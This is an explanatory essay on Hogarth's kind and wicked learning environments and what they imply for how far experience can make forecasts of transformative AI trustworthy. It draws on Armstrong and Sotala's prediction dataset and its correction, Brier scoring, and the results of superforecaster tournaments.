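# Kind and wicked learning environments and the forecasting of AI

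## What makes a learning environment kind or wicked

Robin Hogarth (1942–2024), a psychologist who studied judgement, introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" learning environments in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*. He used them to explain why long experience makes some people good judges and others merely confident. In a kind environment, the situations people learn from match the ones they must later judge, so feedback is accurate. In a wicked environment, the two differ systematically, and feedback is missing or misleading. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the terms in two arguments. The first is that nobody could have learned to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The second is that AI excels in games and other activities with clear feedback and will struggle elsewhere. Both arguments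 depend on the word "wicked", which different authors use to mean different things.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story Hogarth used to introduce the idea, which he took from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its first stages. He thought the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, and he felt patients' tongues before predicting that they would develop it. His predictions always came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

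The physician could see no sign that he was wrong. He had plenty of cases with clear outcomes. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes him as feeling the tongues only of patients he already suspected would develop typhoid. If so, the patients he left alone were more likely to stay free of it, which seemed to confirm his judgement too. Another twenty years on the wards would only have made him more confident.

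Hogarth defined intuitions as judgements "reached with little apparent effort, and typically without conscious awareness". He held that people learn many of their intuitions, perhaps most, and that they don't notice much of this learning. The quality of an intuition therefore depends heavily on where a person learned it. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, wrote that people get accurate and timely feedback in kind environments. In wicked ones, feedback is "lacking or misleading", and people can grow confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

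Hogarth also gives everyday examples. In a passage quoted by the education writer David Didau, a meteorologist has a kind environment because she knows how weather systems develop and soon finds out whether her forecast was right. An emergency-room physician has a wicked one. *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from the business publication Commoncog, reproduces Hogarth's reasons from his 2001 book. Patients with minor complaints go home to their own doctors and patients with serious ones go to another ward, so the emergency staff see only what happens in the short term. The staff also often cannot tell how much a mistake would matter. Antibiotics work on many conditions, so a patient may recover after a wrong diagnosis, while shortness of breath may be a sign of something trivial or something fatal.

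The idea predates the terms "kind" and "wicked". In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why experience does not correct people's great confidence in their judgement, even though study after study had found that experts and non-experts alike judge and predict poorly. They looked at tasks in which people act on a judgement and then use the outcome to grade it. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) later pointed out that people doing such tasks see only part of the evidence, since an employer cannot see how the rejected applicants would have done. The outcomes they do see depend on more than the judge's skill, including how common success is among all candidates, how many candidates are chosen, and how the action itself affects those chosen. Using a formal model built from these factors, they found that people learn overconfidence in poor judgement and keep it under a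 wide range of conditions.

### The setting people learn in and the setting they judge in

The 2015 paper turned this into a classification. Hogarth and colleagues distinguish a learning setting, L, in which a person acquires information, from a target setting, T, in which the person uses it to predict or choose. They drop the assumption that statisticians usually use to justify an inference, which is that the sample and the cases it will apply to come at random from one population. In their running example, a personnel manager selects job candidates by a test score. L contains what the manager has seen of past applicants, and T contains the new candidates. The information in L and T can be related in six ways.

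- Case A: L and T match exactly. The test predicts performance perfectly, with a correlation of 1.0. This is a kind environment.
- Case B: L and T match apart from random error. Better scores go with better performance, with exceptions in both directions. This is also kind.
- Case C: L is a part of T. The manager has never hired anyone who scored below 10 and so has no record of how low scorers perform. This case and the three below it are wicked.
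- Case D: T is a part of L. The local university has lowered its admission standards, so highly qualified graduates no longer turn up among the applicants. The manager has not heard about it and predicts as before.
- Case E: L and T overlap only in part, for systematic reasons. The people the manager hires get excellent mentors, the mentoring lifts their performance, and the manager learns from inflated results.
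- Case F: L and T have nothing in common. The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on performance.

L and T coincide only partly in both case B and case E, but for different reasons. In case B the mismatch comes from random errors, which tend to cancel out as the sample grows, so a manager who waits for more hires will get a better estimate of how useful the test is. In case E it comes from a bias that will affect later hires as much as earlier ones.

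Case F is the least convincing example. A manager who kept honest records of appearance and later performance would correctly learn that the two are unrelated. The case makes more sense when the experience comes from a different setting entirely, as when someone who has only ever hired salespeople has to pick a surgeon.

The classification also helps identify the source of a bad judgement. On this account, if the environment is kind, the error must come from the person, who may for instance have combined the information badly. If it is wicked, even a careful person can go wrong, because people ordinarily assume that L matches T. The assumption is understandable, since it is easy to apply and a judgement often only has to point in the right direction. Even someone who knows that cases are missing has no obvious rule for putting them back.

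Cases C and E can occur together. To see their combined effect, suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs and the manager hires the 50 with the highest test scores. The test is useless because high and low scorers are equally able, and 60% of either group would succeed in the job without help. The firm gives every new hire a mentor, which raises the success rate to 80%.

| | Would succeed with a mentor | Would succeed without a mentor |
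|---|---|---|
| 50 high scorers (hired) | 40 | 30 |
| 50 low scorers (rejected) | 40 | 30 |

The manager sees only one of these four numbers, the 40 at the top left, and credits the test for 40 good hires out of 50. But 30 of the 40 would have done well anyway, and the mentors account for the other 10. The test contributed nothing, since choosing the 50 by lottery would have produced just as many good hires.

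A conscientious manager might find out what became of the people the firm turned away. Suppose they all found similar jobs at firms without mentors, where 30 of the 50 succeeded. Comparing the 80% success rate among the firm's hires with the 60% rate among those it rejected, the manager would see an apparent 20-point benefit from using the test. Across all 100 people, the correlation between passing the test and succeeding is about 0.22, even though the test has no predictive value. The extra data makes the mistake worse because it adds the missing cases without removing the effect of mentoring.

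The employer could expose the test by hiring some low scorers, giving them mentors as well, and comparing the two groups. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter with the same problem, who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service and they tip better, so his theory keeps appearing to be right. To test it, he would have to give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he doesn't. If his judgement is in fact good, the experiment costs him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that knowing about the problem would be enough to make people accept the loss.

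### Noise, missing feedback and misleading feedback

A kind environment can still be difficult. Hogarth and colleagues note that, with enough random error, a person in case B may predict less well than a person in case C, even though case B is kind. Poker also allows learning despite uncertainty. A good player loses many hands, but the better bets pay over thousands of hands, and skill improves.

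Feedback can also be missing. An emergency physician does not hear what happened to the patient, and a manager does not see the rejected applicants at work. Sometimes people cut off feedback themselves. Hogarth and colleagues list the "hot stove" effect, in which a manager tries a new process, gets a bad result at once and never tries it again, and so never finds out whether the result was a fluke. A person can at least notice that feedback is missing, but misleading feedback leaves no gap to notice, because outcomes keep arriving and seem to confirm the person's judgment, as they did for the typhoid doctor and the waiter.

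Hogarth called both of these wicked. Kahneman and Klein classified environments differently. Kahneman had spent his career on the flaws of intuitive judgement and Klein on the skill of firefighters and other practitioners, and they wrote their paper to find out where they disagreed. They settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have validity, meaning that it contains cues to what is going on or what will happen, and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues.

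Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Some nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers asked them about particular incidents and drew out a set of cues, several of them not yet in the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock trading fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information revealed which share would rise, the price would already reflect it.

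They treat wickedness separately from low validity. In their view, the stock market and long-range political forecasting have too little regularity to learn from. They keep "wicked" for environments where a person can observe regularities but the regularities mislead, and their example is again the typhoid doctor. So a reader told that a field is wicked has to ask whether there is nothing to learn, whether there is something to learn but people don't see the results, or whether the results they see teach them the wrong thing.

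An environment with low validity can, oddly, still be kind by Hogarth's definition. A trader might record every pick and score it honestly against the market. If past and future picks are equally worthless, L matches T and the only problem is random error, which makes this an extreme example of case B. The trader gets accurate feedback, which shows that the picks are worthless. This is consistent with Hogarth and colleagues' description of kindness as a necessary but not sufficient condition for accurate intuition.

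Low validity is hard to distinguish from poor feedback in practice. Kahneman and Klein base their view of political forecasting on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated, experienced experts made long-term forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. They argue that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can specify. They may be right, but experts who make long-range forecasts also wait years for each result and collect few of them in a career. Tetlock's finding therefore shows that the experts' experience had not helped, but leaves open whether cues were absent or whether nobody had enough outcomes to find them.

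A single profession can include both kind and wicked environments, depending on the task. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists nurses, physicians and auditors both among the occupations where experts do well and among those where they do badly. An auditor, for example, may be reliable on accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Weather forecasting is Hogarth's model of a kind environment, but even there, forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

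### Environments that change

When the world changes, the past differs from the future. Hogarth and colleagues say that such environments are wicked at one level, and probably examples of case E, but that they can be kind if people can infer from L how things change, as with the cycle of the seasons.

The exception depends on what counts as the information in L. An ice-cream seller with ten years in the trade has seen sales collapse every autumn and recover every spring. The seller has learned this pattern and it will hold next year, so the environment is kind even though January is nothing like July. A seller who opened in May and has known only one summer is in case C, trying to predict winter sales without any winter data. Change does harm when the learner has not experienced the pattern of change, or when the pattern itself shifts and nobody notices, as with the manager whose best applicants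 have stopped applying.

### Epstein's version

Most people who know the terms probably met them in *Range* (2019), in which the journalist David Epstein argues against specialising early. Epstein credits Hogarth but describes something slightly different. In his kind environments, as quoted in Commoncog's *Range*, the same patterns keep recurring and people learn quickly and very accurately how they did. His main examples are golf and chess, where a ball or piece moves according to rules within fixed boundaries and the result is soon clear. *The advantage of being a generalist* (2019), the broadcaster GBH's report of an interview with him, adds clear goals to the list. In wicked domains, Epstein writes, "the rules of the game are often unclear or incomplete", patterns may not repeat or may not be obvious, and feedback is often late, inaccurate or both. He also concludes that the more constrained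 and repetitive a challenge is, the more likely machines are to take it over.

Epstein's *Range* keeps part of Hogarth's point. It says that in the worst environments experience reinforces exactly the wrong lessons, a line the economist Robin Hanson quotes on his blog, Overcoming Bias. But Epstein also defines kind environments by their rules and repetition, which are easier to remember than the accuracy of feedback. A reviewer in The New Atlantis, summarising the idea, added that kind environments have a finite, if large, number of scenarios.

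Hogarth asked how a person's experience relates to the question at hand, whereas Epstein's list mostly describes the activity. Two of Hogarth's own examples show how much the meaning has changed. The typhoid doctor repeated the same simple act and got a clear result each time, so his environment scores well on repetition, but it is about as wicked as an environment can be. The meteorologist has no rulebook or fixed boundaries, and no two weather systems are identical, yet Hogarth counts her environment as kind.

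The same confusion is the target of Commoncog's essay on ill-structured domains. Educational researchers call a domain ill-structured when a single concept takes very different forms from case to case, as "heart attack" does in medicine or "competitive advantage" in business. Arithmetic is well-structured. Commoncog argues that this property is separate from kindness or wickedness, and the separation holds up. A pupil who does sums all year and never gets the marked work back has a well-structured subject and a wicked environment. A doctor who follows up every diagnosis has an ill-structured subject and a fairly kind one. Hogarth's own questions for people who wonder whether to trust an intuition point the same way. He asks how often they have made this kind of judgement, whether they really know their track record, how clear and how quick the feedback was, whether their own actions could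 have distorted it, and how much luck was involved. None of the questions is about fixed rules. (The "wicked problems" of the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, whose 1973 paper made the phrase widely known as a name for social problems with no agreed formulation and no final test of a solution, are a different idea again.)

If wickedness comes from the way people learn, they can reduce it. In a laboratory, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the outcomes of a random process one after another, and the participants' probability judgements were quite accurate on problems that people typically get wrong. Commoncog recommends cruder versions for working life, such as forwarding the outcomes of emergency cases to the doctors who first saw them, and keeping a journal of investment decisions with the reasons written down at the time. Such measures restore missing feedback and can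 help a careful person catch some of the feedback that misleads, but they cannot add predictive cues to a market that has none. If Kahneman and Klein are right that the stock market lacks such cues, an investor who keeps an honest journal for long enough will learn not to trust their own picks.

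## The argument that nobody could have learned to forecast transformative AI

Someone who forecasts the arrival of transformative AI has even less to learn from than the investor with the journal. No such AI has arrived, so every date anyone has ever given is either still in the future or was too early. The argument for distrusting these forecasts has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People acquire skilled judgement only where there are valid cues to learn and feedback to learn them from.
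2. Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive offers neither.
3. So experience in AI does not make a person's timeline forecast (a date, or a probability by a date) trustworthy.

Researchers who study expertise widely accept the first premise. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* draws on work by Hogarth and by Kahneman and Klein to support it.

Hardly anyone in the AI timeline debates of 2025 and 2026 seems to have used Hogarth's terms. Writers on AI who do call things "wicked" tend to take the word from Epstein and write about other subjects. *Rethinking Range in the Age of Generative AI*, for instance, is about what schools should teach. But the idea does appear without the terms. In an online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), one participant gave little weight to the estimates of superforecasters, people chosen for exceptional accuracy on mostly short-range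 questions. One reason was that skill at near-term political questions might not carry over to longer-range ones.

### Which tasks experts can master

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *How We're Predicting AI*. They asked when people expected a machine with human-like cognitive abilities and whether anyone was in a position to know, and they turned to psychology for the second question. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had attributed a disagreement about experts between decision researchers and cognitive scientists to the tasks the experts performed. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists studied people who work on static things, such as physicists. Armstrong and Sotala combined Shanteau's work with Kahneman and Klein's into a list of task properties.

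| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | They disagree |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback | No feedback |
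| Objective analysis possible | Only subjective analysis |
| Problem splits into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Armstrong and Sotala found that only one property clearly favours AI forecasters, namely that people expect them to make errors. They were unsure whether a forecast of human-level AI concerns a thing or a behaviour. They thought feedback was the most important property, and said that most AI experts will never get any on their timelines.

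The rows overlap, so a column of bad marks contains fewer separate reasons for doubt than it appears to. For example, a unique task almost by definition offers no feedback from earlier attempts. Forecasters can also change their marks on some rows. Armstrong and Sotala encourage them to split the problem into parts, practise on related questions that do get answers, and put their reasoning into a model. They were surprised by how many forecasters had done none of this.

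They also argued that if experts with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions cannot come from the training, and everyone should discount them. That is too strong, because although disagreement shows that some of the experts are wrong and leaves an outsider with no easy way to pick the right one, one of them may still know something.

### The 95 predictions and the misread column

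The paper became known for its data. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. The years varied widely, and forecasts were often fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about AI forecasters. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they would otherwise die, but of the 55 forecasts where Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The other is that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years, and the data fit this theory better. Among the 62 forecasts they counted as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The two distributions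 looked almost identical, and 15 forecasts that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had made no visible difference.

Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It had a column for how each forecaster had arrived at the prediction, and exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority". Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread this label. It covered experts who gave no reasons and, apparently, non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who used a model or an argument were counted as "non-experts". Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were counted in both groups.

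Armstrong ran the numbers again with the forecasters in four groups, and Grace published the result.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, though Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. The table still doesn't show which group is right. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

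The argument from task properties still holds because it never relied on the column, and the spread of dates is still very wide. The finding that forecasters prefer dates 10 to 25 years away holds in a weaker form, because outsiders don't share that preference. The resemblance to failed forecasts was never good evidence, because only forecasts with early dates could have failed by 2012. The 15 failures therefore had to be short-range, whatever habits produced them.

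*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, still repeats the original finding that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and does not mention the correction.

### One round in twenty years

In twenty years, a forecaster can predict, check and adjust 240 times on one-month questions, but only once on a twenty-year question. If the forecaster took on a hundred twenty-year questions at once, the answers would all arrive at the end, too late to improve any of the forecasts. Starting a new twenty-year question every month would eventually bring monthly results, but forecasts made a few months apart would cover almost the same two decades and would tend to be right or wrong together.

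*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) lists the shortage of rounds first. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, also worries that short-range practice may teach habits that make long-range forecasts worse. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting next month but may be bad advice for forecasting 2045.

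Sempere's example is a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. In each year without a catastrophe, the first forecaster scores 0.0004 and the second scores 0. The chance of twenty such years in a row is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67%, so after two decades the forecaster who said 0% will probably have the better score. Even over fifty years with one catastrophe, their averages are nearly the same, at 0.0196 for the first and 0.0200 for the second.

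Forecasters might also disagree about the result of their single round of feedback. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" that a forecasting question might use. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning a route can usefully talk about being below or above the cloud, but once they reach its edge they cannot say exactly when they entered it.

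Other hurdles on Sempere's list arise because the outcomes would be so extreme. If AI permanently disempowered humanity, forecasters would learn the answer too late to use it. Forecasters asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth have a reason to say no, because a prize for correctly saying yes would be worth little to people who were already that rich.

### Where past experience could mislead

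A forecaster who gets too little feedback stays ignorant, but experience makes them confidently wrong only if what they learn from (L, in Hogarth's notation) differs systematically from what they predict (T). At least four such differences may exist, and the evidence for them varies.

Everyone who forecasts transformative AI is predicting beyond the range of past data, like the manager who never hired a low scorer, because nobody has seen such an AI. We can only guess whether the patterns seen so far will break down before it arrives. Ord's list of common errors, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, includes extrapolating trends that have no clear finish line. A graph may reliably show that a benchmark score rises every year without showing which score would mean that society is about to change.

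People also remember past forecasts selectively. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open" and has no category for forecasts that came true. Its first entry is Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A visitor who learned about AI forecasting only from this site would conclude that AI always comes later than people say. Forecasters may do the opposite and select their successes. In a review of futurists' records that Sempere quotes, Dan Luu found that those with poor records picked out a few predictions that had come roughly true and used them to promote their next ones. We don't know how much either habit has shifted anyone's timeline.

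The field may also change, making a forecaster's record on one kind of question less useful for the next. Nardo (2026) makes this case about Daniel Kokotajlo in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a detailed forecast of 2026. His technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then AI agents. Most of his political and cultural predictions failed, including a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, he and others forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. This uneven record is documented, though only for one forecaster and his team. Nardo's further claim, that politics and economics will increasingly decide how AI develops, is a conjecture about the next few years.

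Finally, a forecast can alter the thing it predicts, as the waiter's guesses about tips did. The documented case is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of improvement in computer chips. The industry then planned around it. Moore, whom Sarma and colleagues quote, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because each company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted pace. This made the forecast more accurate, so this kind of mismatch does not always hurt accuracy, though it does make it harder to know why a forecast succeeded.

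There is little evidence that forecasts have sped up AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning about AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested and helping DeepMind find funding. That is one participant's opinion, and it concerns Yudkowsky's overall influence more than any date he gave. Sempere points out an opposite effect, in which a high estimate of risk may prompt precautions that reduce the risk and make the estimate look foolish. Nobody has measured either effect on AI timelines.

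### Forecasts that rest on more than intuition

The research behind the argument is mostly about intuition, which forecasters don't have to rely on. An astronomer can predict an eclipse by calculating it, without having learned from the outcomes of earlier guesses. Armstrong and Sotala accept this. They note that simple formulas often beat the experts who supplied the criteria for them, and they recommend looking for forecasters who present a model.

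Forecasters of transformative AI have some measured trends to build on. Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power and investment as robust signals. They rate scaling laws as less robust and specific dates as the least robust. Scaling laws are the observed relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. The ratings assess consistency and independence, not how well a signal predicts the arrival of transformative AI.

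A model also needs inputs, and some of them come from judgement. One well-known approach compares the computing power available for training with estimates of what the human brain uses, and those estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose the available computing power grows tenfold every two years. If two forecasters agree on that trend but their judgements of the amount needed differ by a factor of 10,000, their forecasts will be eight years apart. Using a model therefore answers part of the objection, because it confines intuition to a few inputs that other people can see and dispute.

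How predictable AI is depends largely on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning a lot of labour and money, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Studios often announce release dates for video games that are too optimistic but seldom absurd, even though making a game takes creative work. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not on the verge of a solution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, who work on computer-checked proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Forecasts based on the growth of computing power treat AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala object that forecasters often don't show that no new insight is needed.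 Sarma and colleagues say that whether scaling up existing methods will be enough is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting.

A different objection to the second premise is that forecasters can get feedback along the way, by predicting next year's benchmark scores, investment or computing power and checking the results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress. People who forecast AI therefore get some feedback, but they lack evidence that skill on the interim questions carries over to the final one. Sempere calls it a "Faustian bargain" to weight people's long-range forecasts by their short-range accuracy, though he lists it among the things a funder might reasonably try. The same problem now applies to AI systems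 that make forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that these systems equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds.

Research that Sempere cites offers a little evidence about long-range questions in general. Experts predicting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07 (lower is better), while answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. But if the events happened 8% of the time, someone who said "8%" every time would also score about 0.07. The result shows that a distant date does not make every question impossible to forecast, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can foresee an unprecedented change.

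Feedback also doesn't help people who ignore it. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, another participant pointed out that in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk had promised fully autonomous driving within about a year. Each promise failed quickly and clearly, which makes this a fairly kind environment by Hogarth's standard. The repeated errors were due to Musk or his incentives.

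The conclusion is also too strong. Luu found that the more accurate futurists had deep knowledge of their subjects and a habit of learning from their mistakes, so working in AI may help, particularly with judging which technical obstacles are real. The argument shows only that years in the field are not enough by themselves to make someone's predicted date for transformative AI trustworthy.

### Early dates and late dates

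People usually use the argument against those who expect AI soon, but it applies equally to those who expect it late. A forecaster who had no way to learn to predict AGI's arrival by 2030 also had no way to learn to rule it out. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay of November 2025, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%. That confidence would be justified only if similar forecasts were right more than 999 times in a thousand, and no one has had the practice needed to become that reliable.

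The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argues that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that if forecasters had to know how to build a technology before giving any probability to its arrival, nobody could forecast any invention. Hattiangadi's objection differs from the argument about learning, under which forecasters can still give a probability, but a less confident one.

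Armstrong and Sotala rightly concluded that people should dramatically increase the uncertainty in any AI timeline. A forecaster might put 80% of their probability on the decade from 2035 to 2045, with 10% before it and 10% after. If the evidence justifies only 50% for that decade, 30 percentage points must move outside it, and splitting them evenly puts 25% on each side. The forecaster's probability of AI before 2035 rises from 10% to 25% because they know less than they thought. The split need not be even, but the argument about learning gives no reason to move all 30 points to one side.

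Ord reaches a similar view in *Broad Timelines*, arguing that the evidence is not enough to determine the date and that people should spread their expectations over a wide range. A commenter in the forum discussion agreed with much of this but argued that most people should still focus on early dates, because if AI comes soon, there is less time and fewer people are working on the problem, so each person's effort counts for more. This argument is about where work does the most good, so someone can accept it and still think a late arrival is more likely.

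Forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon can be proved wrong sooner, though. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to start in 2027. By 2028 the group should know whether it was right, if people can agree on what would count as an intelligence explosion. A forecast of 2060 can't be proved wrong before then unless transformative AI arrives earlier.

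## How experts and superforecasters have scored on AI questions

Nobody can score a forecast for 2060 yet, but Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting shorter-range forecasts that could be scored. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered about 82,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did worse than simple rules, such as assuming the recent trend would continue. Kahneman and Klein based their view that long-range political forecasting is impossible on this work.

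Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, found people who could do better. He and Barbara Mellers entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament on world affairs, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Most questions closed within a year. The researchers taught some volunteers a little probability, put some into teams and scored everyone. Each year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that these people stayed accurate over several years, which lucky guessers would not have done.

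This shows that world politics contains cues to the next few months, and that people can learn them if they are given feedback. It doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein, who were writing about long-range forecasts. A tournament is a deliberately built kind learning environment. The organisers word each question so that an outsider could judge the answer, set a closing date and publish the scores, and new questions look much like the ones participants have already answered.

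Questions about AI are more technical than most of the questions superforecasters have been tested on, and they may take decades to resolve. Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is limited evidence that superforecasters are accurate on technical subjects, over long periods or about events unlike those of the past.

### What a low probability costs

As a formula, the Brier score for a single question is (p − o)², with p the probability and o the outcome.

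| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

A forecaster who says 2% gains just under 0.01 on one who says 10% each time the event doesn't happen, and loses 0.15 each time it does. Over a long run of such questions, saying 2% scores better as long as fewer than 6% of the events happen. Practice on questions about coups and invasions, most of which never occur, therefore teaches people to give low numbers, the kind of short-range habit that worried Sempere.

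### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that works with Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. It put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Some questions were due to resolve within two or three years and some not until 2100. Participants refined their forecasts in teams, and the institute gave prizes for well-argued reasons as well as for accuracy. It couldn't wait for the outcomes of the distant questions, so it graded those by "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

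The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile judge, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. Only nine experts answered the date question and only five answered the Bostrom question. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

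In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, and for the chance of such growth by 2100. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave medians of 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same mistake, with medians of 16% and 10%. People with excellent short-range records can evidently give long-range forecasts that contradict each other, and they have not yet seen an outcome that would make them notice.

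By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group of forecasters had assigned to what AI then achieved. The MATH benchmark consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

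| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast 0.84. A perfect forecast would score 0, so both were far off.

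The superforecasters' four misses in the same direction are not four separate pieces of evidence, because all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If progress in language models alone determined all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, and the four misses in the table would reflect one large mistake about language models.

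Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

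The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

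The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, so identifying the best short-range forecasters would not have settled the argument about AI risk.

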